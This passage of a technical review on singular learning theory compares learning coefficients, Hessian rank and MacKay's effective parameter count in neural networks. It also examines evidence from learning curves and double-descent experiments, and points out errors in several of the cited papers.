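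Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for every polynomial in two variables. Finding the right change of variable can take infinitely many steps, so they identify the cases in which this happens and treat them separately. They apply the algorithm to polynomial networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and find that λ can fall as the number of layers increases.

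### Three solutions with the same predictions

Reduced-rank regression is a linear network with a narrow hidden layer. Muta and Imaizumi solve a case with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 26 weights. The correct function copies the first input to the first output and sets the other nine outputs to zero. One hidden unit is enough for this, so the other is spare. They compare three solutions that differ only in the spare unit's weights:

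- **Incoming weights zero:** the unit receives nothing, but has a weight of 1 to the second output.
- **Outgoing weights zero:** the unit has a weight of 1 from the second input, but sends nothing on.
- **All weights zero:** the unit neither receives nor sends anything.

The Hessian rank is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights alter the function to first order. The working unit has 13 weights but adds only 12 to the rank, because multiplying its incoming weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. When the spare unit's three incoming weights are zero, changing any of them also alters the function. One combination of these changes has the same effect as a change to the working unit's weights, so the rank is 12 + 3 − 1 = 14. When the spare unit's ten outgoing weights are zero instead, the same reasoning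 gives 12 + 10 − 1 = 21. When all the spare unit's weights are zero, changing only its incoming or only its outgoing weights has no effect, so the rank stays at 12.

The table compares these ranks with MacKay's count and 2λ. It assumes uncorrelated inputs with variance one, so every nonzero eigenvalue is 2 or 4.

| Spare unit | N_eff at z = 0.1 | Hessian rank | 2λ | Upper limit on 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
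| Incoming weights zero | 13.4 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Outgoing weights zero | 20.0 | 21 | 21 | 23.5 |
| All weights zero | 11.5 | 12 | 14 | 19 |

The counts disagree only when all the spare unit's weights are zero. Let a be its two weights from the second and third inputs, and b its nine weights to the second through tenth outputs. The unit has an effect only if it both receives a signal and passes it on, so in suitable coordinates this part of the loss behaves like |a|²|b|². The loss is small if either factor is close to zero. The fraction of the volume where both entries of a are within √ε of zero is proportional to ε, while the fraction where all nine entries of b are is proportional to ε^(9/2). The region where a is near zero therefore makes up almost all of the low-loss volume, so this part of the loss has λ = 1. This adds 2 to 2λ, which accounts for the difference between 12 and 14. The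 three remaining directions are exactly flat.

This is good evidence for 2λ as a measure of complexity around a singular solution. Near the solution with an all-zero spare unit, almost all the low-loss volume lies next to solutions where a is zero and b is not, and the rank at those solutions is 14. The rank is 12 only on a set with no volume. A Bayesian posterior spreads over the whole neighbourhood, so its free energy grows with a coefficient of 7, not 6. Changing the cut-off z cannot correct MacKay's count, because lowering z only brings the count closer to 12.

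The two counts agree in Muta and Imaizumi's other solved example, a linear network with layers of 5, 3, 2 and 1 units, 23 weights and a correct output of zero. They set one weight matrix to zero and give the others full rank. The Hessian rank and 2λ are then both 5, 3 or 2, depending on whether the first, middle or last matrix is zero. For the last case the paper prints λ = ½, but its formula gives λ = 1, and ½ would violate the inequality that the example is meant to illustrate.

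### A bound on test error

Muta and Imaizumi also use λ to limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They consider all weights within a distance δ of a solution w₀ that achieves the best possible loss. Their proof bounds the covering number, which is how many small balls one needs to cover the loss functions that those weights produce. With high probability, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

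96 √(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here B is the largest loss in the neighbourhood, L measures how sensitive the loss on a single example is to the weights, and C is a constant. The margin η can be any positive number, and the bound fails with probability at most exp(−nη²/(2B²)).

In reduced-rank regression, with the same L and B, the main term is 18% smaller when the spare unit's incoming weights are zero than when its outgoing weights are zero. The bound can therefore differ between solutions that make identical predictions. It applies to any training method that ends near w₀, not just to Bayesian averaging.

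However, the bound gives no reason to prefer 2λ to the rank. The proof first bounds the covering number using the rank as the exponent, then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large, so keeping the rank would give a bound at least as tight. The bound is also loose. L is at least 1, and if L = B = 1 and 2λ = 14, the main term is larger than B until n reaches about 129,000. The term Cδ² does not shrink with more data unless the neighbourhood shrinks too.

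### Rescaled weights

Rescaling the weights can change MacKay's count without changing the function, as in the earlier example with loss ½(ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 gives the same function, and the only nonzero Hessian eigenvalue there is a² + 1/a². At a = 1 the eigenvalue is 2, and MacKay's count with z = 1 is 0.67. At a = 10 the eigenvalue is 100.01, and the count is 0.99. The Hessian's rank and 2λ are both 1 everywhere on the curve.

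Muta and Imaizumi cite a 2017 result of Dinh and colleagues that, in networks of rectified linear units, rescaling weights between layers can make a minimum arbitrarily flat or sharp without changing the network's function. This is a serious problem if MacKay's count is meant to measure a function's complexity. It is less of a problem for his original question of how far the data narrow a given prior. A Gaussian prior centred on zero treats a = 1 and a = 10 differently, and the data confine the weights more tightly around a = 10.

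A smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves both 2λ and the rank unchanged, so invariance is no reason to prefer 2λ to the rank. Both can differ between models that produce the same set of functions. For example, when the functions cx^k have c as their parameter, 2λ = 1 for every correct function. Graziani's network produces the same functions with c = ba^k, but its 2λ is 1/k when the correct function is zero.

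### Curvature too small for the data to detect

λ has the opposite weakness to MacKay's count, since it gives full weight to any positive curvature, even one too small for the data to detect. A tiny curvature can also hide a higher-order rise that matters more. Take the loss w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w². The quadratic term is the larger one only when w is within 0.001 of zero, where the loss is below 2 × 10⁻¹². A dataset can distinguish differences in loss of about 1/n, so this region becomes relevant only at around 10¹² examples. Until then the free energy grows by about ¼ log n, as it would for w⁴ alone. The theoretical λ is ½, which is too high for any realistic dataset. The rank is 1, which gives the same answer. With z = 10⁻⁴, MacKay's count is 0.02, which is far too low because it ignores the quartic term.

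With a million examples and a weak pull towards the solution, the sampled estimate λ̂ would be close to ¼. It equals half of MacKay's count only in a quadratic basin. Elsewhere it depends on how much the loss actually rises at the chosen temperature, so λ̂ can be a better measure of complexity for a dataset of a given size than either the exact λ or a count of eigenvalues.

### Tests on GELU and ReLU networks

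Muta and Imaizumi tested the inequality between the rank and 2λ on networks for which they had no formula for λ. The networks had three inputs and one output, and used either rectified linear units (ReLU) or GELU, a smooth alternative. Some had one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units, and others had five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units each. The correct output was always zero. They built five solutions for each network by hand. In these solutions, between zero and four units in the last hidden layer had incoming weights of zero, and the other units in that layer had outgoing weights of zero. The remaining weights were random.

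For the GELU network with five hidden units and 20 weights, we can work out the rank as for reduced-rank regression. If all five outgoing weights are zero, changing each one adds a different function to the output, so the rank is 5. A unit whose incoming weights are zero can add any linear function of the three inputs, to first order. With one such unit, the rank is 3 + 4 = 7, where the 3 comes from the linear functions and the 4 from the other units. With two, it is 3 + 3 = 6, because both add the same linear functions.

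With two such units, the linear effects can cancel, but the remaining quadratic effects cannot, except for special values of the outgoing weights. The loss therefore rises quartically along three directions, each of which adds 1/2 to 2λ, so 2λ is 7.5 while the rank is 6. This shows that an ordinary smooth network with redundant units can have quartic terms like the one in w₁² + w₂⁴.

Muta and Imaizumi compared the computed eigenvalues with sampled estimates and report that for GELU, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations. This only weakly supports the theorem. They used 1,024 examples, β = 1/log n and g = 1, which puts the cut-off at 0.007. In a quadratic basin, 2λ̂ would be MacKay's count at that cut-off, so it would roughly track the number of eigenvalues above 0.007 in any case. Their chains were also short (2,500 steps of size 0.0003),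 which would roughly double the effective cut-off.

The exact 2λ is guaranteed to be at least the rank. Muta and Imaizumi apply this guarantee to the estimate 2λ̂, which they suggest using to decide how many eigenvalues to treat as nonzero. But in a quadratic basin, 2λ̂ is always below the rank unless the rank is zero.

The ReLU results did not clearly support the inequality, which the paper attributes to ReLU not being analytic. A more specific problem is that four of the five chosen solutions contain a unit with zero incoming weights. Such a unit receives exactly zero for every example, which is the one point where ReLU has no derivative, so the Hessian does not exist at those solutions. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether 2λ tracks the complexity of trained ReLU networks, whose units rarely receive exactly zero for every example.

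### Networks with known coefficients

Deep linear networks are the largest family of networks with an exact formula for the global learning coefficient. Aoyagi derived the formula in 2024 for any depth and any layer widths. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates it and extends it to networks with bias terms, assuming that the network can represent the correct function. For the reduced-rank example, the formula gives 7, the smallest of the three values above.

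The formula also shows how large the gap between the rank and 2λ can be. The table gives the results for networks with 10 units in every layer, no biases and a correct output of zero.

| Weight matrices | Weights | Hessian rank with all weights zero | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 75 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 55 |

With two or more matrices, the loss at zero has no quadratic terms, so MacKay's count is zero at every cut-off. The Bayesian penalty is still 37.5 log n for two matrices. Adding layers increases the number of weights but lowers 2λ, which Aoyagi gives as one theoretical reason why depth helps. But the advantage depends on how simple the correct function is. If it is a linear map of full rank, the formula gives 2λ = 100 at every depth.

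Aoyagi also derives an exact formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The units' on–off boundaries divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. The hidden units fall into groups, and λ is the sum of the coefficients of the corresponding linear networks. Aoyagi also gives a result for softmax outputs, which depend only on the differences between the outputs before the softmax.

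For other activation functions, most general results are upper bounds. One way to get a bound is to find a solution where the set of minima is smooth, since λ is easier to calculate there and the smallest λ over all solutions cannot exceed that value. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) develops this method, but the bound can be far from tight for neural networks. A network with one input, one output, 100 tanh units and no biases has 200 weights and computes Σ a_j tanh(b_j x). Suppose the correct output is zero. If all the outgoing weights a_j are zero and the incoming weights b_j all differ in size, the rank and 2λ are both 100.

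*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a bound that also applies where the set of minima is not smooth. For the tanh network with all weights zero, it gives 2λ = 10, although the Hessian rank is 0. Expanding the output in powers of x shows why. Apart from constant factors, the coefficient of x is Σ a_j b_j, that of x³ is Σ a_j b_j³, and so on through the odd powers. A low loss requires all of these to be small. Shrinking the incoming weights b_j makes the higher coefficients negligible, but reduces the volume in all 100 of those directions.

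Kurumadani describes finding the best compromise as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of incoming weights, each coefficient uses as much of it as its power of b, and 2λ is the number of coefficients that fit, starting with the lowest power. With 100 incoming weights, the first ten coefficients use the whole budget, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. The result matches the known exact values for networks with one input, but can exceed the true learning coefficient for networks with two or more. The bound covers smooth activations such as tanh and swish for general correct functions, but polynomial activations only when the correct function needs no hidden units.

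An older general bound also balances the size of the incoming weights against volume. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) shows that this bound is exact for networks with one input and one output, and notes that how λ depends on network size is unknown in other cases. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) bounds the growth of the free energy for ReLU networks with more layers than they need. In one case, the coefficient of log n is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network that generated the data.

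For networks whose activation is a power of the input, Graziani proves that 2λ equals the number of weights minus the number of continuous symmetries, provided the correct function makes full use of the architecture and the rank is as high as possible at every solution. With one hidden layer, the rank condition always holds if the power is at least 3, there are no more hidden units than inputs and no more outputs than hidden units. For example, a network with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units and 2 outputs has 15 weights and 3 rescaling symmetries, so both 2λ and the rank are 12. If the rank drops at some solution, λ is strictly smaller than the formula gives. In these networks, as in reduced-rank regression, the two counts agree when the solution uses every unit fully and can differ when there is redundancy.

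Researchers have also found λ for several models with hidden variables. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks and factor analysis. Lin used one such model to check the free-energy formula on real data. The model had nine parameters and described how often relatives visited 132 patients with schizophrenia and how long the patients had spent in hospital. The exact log evidence was −273.2. The BIC, which uses 4.5 in place of λ, gave −280.8, an error of 7.6. Using the correct λ of 3.5 gave −275.9, an error of 2.7. The Hessian has rank 7 at the solution he used, so a penalty based on the rank would have done equally well.

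No exact formula yet covers deep nonlinear networks in general, including transformers.

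## Evidence from learning curves: learning capacity

A learning curve plots a model's test loss against its number of training examples, n, and can be used to measure the learning coefficient, λ, where no formula exists. The excess test loss of Bayesian prediction falls like λ/n, so the slope of the loss against 1/n gives λ. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ this way for small networks. LaMont and Wiggins had already defined a version of λ for any n, the learning capacity, in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017).

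### Sample size as inverse temperature

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), in suitable units. A Bayesian posterior weights parameters w in proportion to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)), where φ is the prior and L_n is the average loss on n examples. The average loss therefore corresponds to the energy, the prior to the number of states near w, and n to 1/T. With few examples, many parameter settings remain plausible, much as a hot system moves among many states.

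Physicists obtain the average energy by differentiating the logarithm of the total weight. The statistical counterpart, U(n), is the expected increase in free energy from one more example, which equals the expected test loss. Heat capacity is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. Since temperature is now 1/n,

learning capacity = −n² dU/dn

For a regular model, U(n) ≈ L₀ + d/(2n), where L₀ is the lowest loss the model can reach, so the capacity is d/2. This matches the equipartition theorem of physics, in which each quadratic degree of freedom adds one half to the heat capacity. For a singular model, the λ log n term in the free energy gives a capacity of λ. LaMont and Wiggins write γ for 2λ. If the multiplicity m is above 1, the capacity approaches λ slowly. With m = 2, the log log n term still lowers it by 0.10 at n = 50,000. These results come from differentiating a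 large-n formula twice, which assumes that the neglected remainder varies smoothly with n.

The analogy can also use Watanabe's inverse temperature β in place of the sample size n. LaMont and Wiggins prefer n because ordinary Bayesian inference uses only β = 1, and because the average energy equals the test loss only when n is varied. When β is varied instead, the heat capacity is the variance estimate of λ in Imai's *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019). Imai fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to data from a single Gaussian, for which λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations at each sample size, the mean estimate fell from 0.835 with 50 examples to 0.764 with 1,000 examples.

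Recent related work mostly varies β or another temperature, and none of the three papers below measures how test loss falls with n. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) identifies specific heat with the singular fluctuation, a second coefficient in Watanabe's theory that governs the gap between training and test loss. The proof equates the sum of the posterior variances of each example's log-likelihood with the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. For the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, the sum is about 1 and the variance of the total is ½, so the identity fails even in a regular model. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) also varies β, and finds peaks in the fluctuations of mixtures, reduced-rank regression and neural networks where the posterior moves between competing configurations. In *Neural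 Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025), the temperature is the learning rate, so its "heat capacity" is a different quantity.

### Capacity in models with exact answers

Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvatures h_i, the prior is Gaussian with precision α, and the true parameters come from that prior. Differentiating the free energy once and then again gives

U(n) = L₀ + N_eff/(2n)

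learning capacity = ½ Σ [h_i/(h_i + α/n)]²

The height of the learning curve above its floor therefore gives MacKay's count, while its slope gives the same sum of squares as the variance estimate of λ. For the five-direction example spectrum, with n = 50,000 and α = 100, the capacity is 1.88, so twice the capacity is 3.76, compared with a MacKay count of 4.14. Adding the 1,000 shallow directions raises MacKay's count to 14 but raises twice the capacity only to 3.86.

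Chen and colleagues derive the sum of squares in an appendix to *Learning Capacity*, but their main text uses an approximation that subtracts a multiple of the average of 1/h_i from d/2. This approximation diverges if any eigenvalue h_i is zero and requires all of them to be far above the cut-off, so it doesn't apply to the widely spread spectra of trained networks.

LaMont and Wiggins also solve models in which curvature gives the wrong capacity or is undefined. One is a uniform distribution between zero and an unknown endpoint. This one-parameter model has no Fisher matrix, because the loss has a corner at the true endpoint, and its capacity is exactly 1, twice the regular value. This follows from the volume law, because overestimating the endpoint raises the loss in proportion to the error, so the low-loss volume shrinks like ε¹. Another is a Gaussian whose mean must be a whole number.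 Its capacity is ½ per dimension while the data cannot distinguish neighbouring integers and falls to zero once they can, even though the curvature of the likelihood stays the same.

Their singular example models lifetimes in a population of two species with different decay rates. It has three free parameters, the two rates and the proportion of one species. With 100 observations and equal proportions, the capacity was 1.5, half the parameter count. When one species was absent, the capacity fell to 0.61 because the data contained almost no information about that species' rate. The drop is in the direction singular theory predicts, but results at one sample size cannot show that the capacity converges to λ as the sample grows.

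LaMont and Wiggins use such cases to argue against defining a "sloppy" model by its Fisher eigenvalues. A Gaussian with very different variances across dimensions has widely spread eigenvalues, yet with enough data it predicts like any other regular model. They propose instead calling a model sloppy if its capacity is below d/2.

### Measuring capacity by retraining

Chen and colleagues used the definition to measure learning capacity experimentally. For images, they used 14 sample sizes from 200 to 50,000. At each size, they drew four subsets of the data, split each into five folds, and trained five networks from different starting weights for each held-out fold. They estimated U(n) by averaging the held-out loss of the resulting 100 networks.

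Differentiating these noisy averages directly would amplify the noise. Chen and colleagues instead assume that capacity follows an S-shaped curve in log n,

learning capacity = a / (1 + exp(b − c log n))

They integrate this to get a formula for the test loss and choose a, b and c to fit the measured losses. A seventh-degree polynomial, constrained so that the capacity rises with n, gave similar results. The table shows the estimates at the largest sample size. The MNIST task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text.

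| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| All-CNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
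| LSTM (recurrent, with memory cells) | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

Chen and colleagues report that capacity is between 0.04% and 1.9% of the number of weights. An ordinary parameter adds only one half to capacity, so a fair comparison with the number of weights requires doubling these figures. The result is still small, between 0.08% and 3.8%.

The differences between networks are much less certain. On MNIST the two capacities differ by 378, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 600 if their errors are independent. The CIFAR-10 difference is also well within its uncertainty. Only the two text models clearly differ, and the LSTM has the higher capacity and the lower test loss.

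Chen and colleagues propose the opposite pattern, that networks with lower capacity have lower test loss at a fixed sample size. They tested this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Averaged over sample sizes, the correlation across networks was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2. They describe the MNIST and CIFAR-10 correlations as good, but the CIFAR-10 correlation is weak.

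Capacity and test loss are also correlated partly because both come from the same curve. The test loss at n equals its floor L₀ plus the integral of capacity divided by k², over all sample sizes k above n. If two models have the same floor and one has higher capacity at every sample size, it must also have higher loss. This can fail when the floors differ, which plausibly explains the results for the text models. For example, a model that learns nothing has zero capacity but a poor loss. A nearest-neighbour classifier came close to this on the financial dataset Numerai, where its capacity and performance were both low.

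The text figures also have a units problem. Chen and colleagues give n as 2 million for WikiText-2 in their results but list training sizes of at most 40,000 rows in their setup description. If the loss is an average per token, counting rows instead of tokens would divide the capacity by about 50.

The synthetic data give better evidence that capacity tracks task difficulty. A fixed random network labelled 200-dimensional inputs, with the variance falling by a factor of e^κ from one dimension to the next. For the same fully connected architecture, the capacity was 1,117 ± 221 at κ = 0.1, 870 ± 338 at κ = 1, 112 ± 39 at κ = 10 and 70 ± 19 at κ = 20. The fall from the first two values to the last two is well outside the error bars. The absolute values are harder to accept, because at κ = 20 the inputs lie almost on a line, where a two-class rule should need few parameters, yet a capacity of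 70 corresponds to 140 parameters.

Chen and colleagues also compared fully connected networks with 10 to 100 hidden units. At n = 50,000, test loss showed double descent as the number of weights increased, rising and then falling again. When they plotted test loss against capacity instead, it had a significant upward trend at five smaller sample sizes but not at 50,000. A straight-line trend also cannot rule out a second fall.

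### Agreement with a Hessian count

For the two MNIST networks, Chen and colleagues compared learning capacity with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above the threshold from the PAC-Bayes bound. The two measures had the same order of magnitude, and both were far below the number of weights. Across sample sizes, their rank correlation was 0.99 for the fully connected network and 0.2 (p = 0.37) for LeNet.

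The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the fitted curve makes capacity rise with n, and any other quantity that rises steadily with n would correlate almost perfectly with it. A threshold count tends to rise with n because more data lower the threshold. For the same reason, the LeNet result mainly shows that its threshold count had no clear trend with n, which is possible because the prior precision also varied between networks.

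Two quite different procedures, one using only test losses and the other the curvature at a trained solution, both gave small numbers. This agreement in size counts against the idea that either method merely recovers the number of weights. But an estimate of 609 ± 560 is compatible with anything from about 50 to 1,170, and the extra factor of two in a parameter count adds to the uncertainty.

The agreement also doesn't favour either tradition. In a quadratic basin, shallow directions add little to either measure, so the two should be similar whether or not higher-order terms matter elsewhere. A sharper test would use a model whose Hessian rank and 2λ are known to differ. For a linear network with two 10-by-10 weight matrices and a correct output of zero, the Hessian at zero weights gives a count of 0, while the Bayesian learning curve should give a capacity approaching 37.5.

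Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical link, equating the complexity term of a PAC-Bayes bound with capacity divided by n. Their derivation replaces d log n with d from one line to the next, which drops a factor of log n, or 10.8 at n = 50,000. The bound's complexity term corresponds to the free energy, whereas capacity comes from the second derivative of the free energy.

### What retraining measures

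The method doesn't require a Hessian or sampling around a solution, so it works for models without weights. Chen and colleagues applied it to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and found capacities of about 0.1% of the number of leaves. Capacity kept rising with n when the trees could grow freely, but levelled off when each tree had at most 100 leaves.

Learning capacity estimated from a learning curve describes a training procedure applied to a kind of data, not one trained network. Even a perfect Bayesian learning curve would give only the global learning coefficient in the large-sample limit, so it could not be used to distinguish a degenerate solution from a less degenerate one with the same predictions.

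Ordinary training also departs from the Bayesian curve. For a single best-fitting setting of the weights, the excess loss falls as C/n, and Murfet and colleagues note that the constant C is generally larger than λ in singular models. In their experiments, even averaging over only the last layers of a network gave better predictions than a single setting. Chen and colleagues cite a result from physics in which the error of a perceptron with d weights depends on the learning rule. The error is 0.625d/n when predicting with a random draw from the posterior and 0.442d/n when using the Bayes rule.

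Results on whether learning capacity depends on the training method are mixed. Two wide residual networks, one trained with stochastic gradient descent and the other with Adam, had similar capacities, but estimates from Langevin sampling were much larger than those from ordinary training.

Two details of the cross-validation could also inflate the estimates. Each network trains on only 80% of its subset, but the formula treats its loss as if the network had trained on all n examples. If the excess loss is λ/n, this makes the capacity 25% too high. Chen and colleagues also say the subsets were drawn with replacement. Unless they removed duplicates before making the folds, about 55% of held-out CIFAR-10 images would have had a copy in the training folds at n = 50,000, compared with 0.3% at n = 200. The test loss would then fall too steeply as n grew.

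### Plateaus and power laws

The S-shaped curve requires capacity to level off eventually. Chen and colleagues report a plateau for most of their networks, but not for All-CNN or the LSTM. Research on scaling laws gives reason to doubt that there is a plateau for language models in particular. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models from scratch on children's stories and WikiText. The loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents they could predict from two statistics of the text.

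If the excess loss is A/n^a with a below 1, the capacity is aA·n^(1−a), which keeps growing with n. At a = ½ it roughly triples with each tenfold increase in data. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) derives exponents below 1 for kernel regression, which is linear in fixed features, when the eigenvalues of the data covariance fall off as a power law.

The quadratic formula shows how this can happen. If the i-th curvature is proportional to 1/i², MacKay's count grows like √n as the cut-off falls, so the excess loss N_eff/(2n) falls like 1/√n. A model with finitely many parameters that can represent the truth must eventually return to a 1/n curve, because λ is at most d/2. Until then, a count that depends on n can describe the learning curve that λ alone gets wrong.

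## Hessian counts and test error in trained networks

When the training data stay fixed and the network grows, the test loss often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, so the number of parameters predicts the loss poorly. In 2020, Maddox and colleagues computed MacKay's count for deep networks from the training data alone and found that it closely tracked the second fall. Their study is the main evidence linking the count to test error in deep networks.

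### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it to work by physicists in 1989. The peak usually comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data, including the noise. Classical statistics explains the rise, since a more flexible model can fit more noise, but not why the loss falls again as the model grows further.

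Maddox and colleagues explain the second fall in test loss by the number of directions that the data determine. At the threshold, only a few precise settings of the weights fit the data, so many directions are steep and the count is high. A larger network has many more settings that fit, and those in flat regions take up a growing share of the volume. Training is therefore more likely to end in a flat region, where the count is lower, and they expect the test loss to be lower too.

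The prediction applies only to models that fit their training data about equally well. A network too small to learn anything can have few steep directions and still predict badly. MacKay's evidence has a separate term for the fit, and comparing counts alone leaves out that term. Maddox and colleagues therefore included only networks with a training loss below 0.1 in the correlations they report.

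### ResNets and convolutional networks

The main experiment used ResNet18 image classifiers of varying width, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each network trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. The count was then calculated from estimates of about 100 of the largest Hessian eigenvalues. Among the networks that fit the training data, the count and the test loss both fell as width increased.

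With the original labels, double descent appeared in the test loss but not in the test error rate. The peak in the loss therefore came from overconfident wrong predictions more than from extra mistakes. When Maddox and colleagues replaced 20% of the labels with wrong ones, the error rate also showed double descent, and the count followed it.

The match between the curves is weaker evidence than it appears. Past the threshold, the test loss falls as width increases, so any quantity that also falls steadily with width, such as minus the logarithm of the number of parameters, will correlate strongly with it.

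A second experiment avoids this problem by varying the depth of convolutional networks as well as their width. Networks with the same number of parameters could then have very different test losses. Wide, shallow networks fit the training data but had high counts and high test losses, while deeper ones had lower counts and lower test losses. This is the best evidence in the study that the count measures something that the number of parameters does not.

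Maddox and colleagues also compared the count with other measures, including the path-norm, which is computed by squaring every weight, feeding in an input of all ones, adding up the outputs and taking the square root. The calculation uses no curvature or training data. The table shows how the count and the logarithm of the path-norm correlate with test loss and test error.

| Networks | Count, test loss | Log path-norm, test loss | Count, test error | Log path-norm, test error |
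|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, original labels | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Convolutional, varied width and depth | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ResNet18, 20% wrong labels | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Maddox and colleagues also report correlations with the gap between training and test performance. Across all nine comparisons, the log path-norm does better than the count in six. They found the logarithm only after trying many ways to improve the path-norm, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards it. They prefer the count because it comes with an explanation of why a network should generalise. That preference is reasonable, but the correlations do not support that explanation over a measure that ignores curvature.

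Another measure of flatness gave the opposite result. It is the amount of random noise, added at the same scale to every weight, that raises the training error by 0.1. For the ResNets with the original labels, sharpness by this measure had a correlation of −0.84 with test loss, so sharper networks tended to have lower test loss. Maddox and colleagues point out that noise of a given size per weight moves a larger network further in total, which makes larger networks look sharper.

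### Moving the weights of a trained classifier

If the count correctly reflects which directions matter, large moves along flat directions should not change the predictions. Maddox and colleagues tested this on a network with 2,181 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvector of the Hessian. They trained it on 1,000 examples to separate two classes of points in the plane. A random move of length about 10, roughly half the length of the weight vector, within the space of the 500 flattest directions left every predicted label unchanged. A move of length 0.1 within the space of the three steepest directions visibly shifted the boundary between the classes.

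They repeated the test on a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, this time moving the weights in all directions except the 200 steepest. Even as the moves became large, the network gave more than 99% of both training and test images the same label as before. The test images matter because, even in a linear model, a move along a flat direction can change predictions on inputs outside the training set.

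They interpret the result as compression, since the flat directions hold no further information about the function. The better reading is that the weights need less precision along flat directions, which saves bits. A handful of coordinates along the steep directions would not be enough to store the network, because one would also need the directions themselves, and each is a list of 2,181 numbers that depends on the trained weights. The number of bits depends on the volume of acceptable weights, which curvature only approximates.

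The test also cannot distinguish an exactly flat direction from one along which the loss rises at fourth order. Suppose moving a distance u along any of the 500 directions adds 0.0001u⁴ to the loss. A random move of length 10 covers about 0.45 along each direction, so the total rise is about 0.006, too small to notice in a plot. Yet these directions would add 250 to 2λ, whereas exactly flat ones would add nothing.

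Such weak quartic terms would hardly matter for a network trained on 1,000 examples, because the data would still allow moves of more than one unit along each direction. The experiment therefore supports the practical claim that the data barely constrain many directions in the network's parameter space. Finding out whether 2λ and the Hessian rank differ there requires measuring how fast the loss rises with distance, while allowing for curved valleys.

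A change of label is also a coarse test for a confident classifier, because the probability of the predicted class can fall from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing the label. Maddox and colleagues partly answer this by plotting the loss, which looked constant over a plane chosen at random from the 2,000 flattest directions. They add that the loss eventually rises, but only after moving the weights a distance much greater than the length of the weight vector.

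### The cut-off and the missing eigenvalues

The count depends on the cut-off z, but Maddox and colleagues do not give its value where they describe the eigenvalue calculations for the large networks. MacKay's theory suggests z = α/n, which corresponds to the weight decay added to the average loss. A weight decay of 10⁻⁴ therefore gives z = 10⁻⁴ and, with 50,000 training images, a prior variance of 0.2. They instead describe the weight decay as roughly equivalent to a prior variance of 1,000, which would make z about 2 × 10⁻⁸, 5,000 times smaller. They report that changing z left the results qualitatively the same in a smaller experiment on Bayesian regression, but this does not show that the same is true for a ResNet.

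A natural break in the spectrum could make the choice unnecessary, but whether one appears seems to depend on the data. Maddox and colleagues refer to earlier work that found a gap between a few large eigenvalues and a mass of small ones. More recently, *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) compared a nonlinear network with a linear one that has 900 non-flat directions. When the inputs were rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, the nonlinear network's eigenvalues changed noticeably in size around the 900th. With the inputs' original variances, there was no sharp change at that point.

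Setting z to zero turns the count into the Hessian rank, which doesn't solve the problem either. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) tests the rank as an effective parameter count for networks that learn to copy another network. The rank works for linear and quadratic networks, whose functions reduce to polynomials with a limited number of coefficients. For networks that use the error function, a smooth S-shaped activation, the Hessian had full rank however large the network was, so the rank was the same as the ordinary parameter count.

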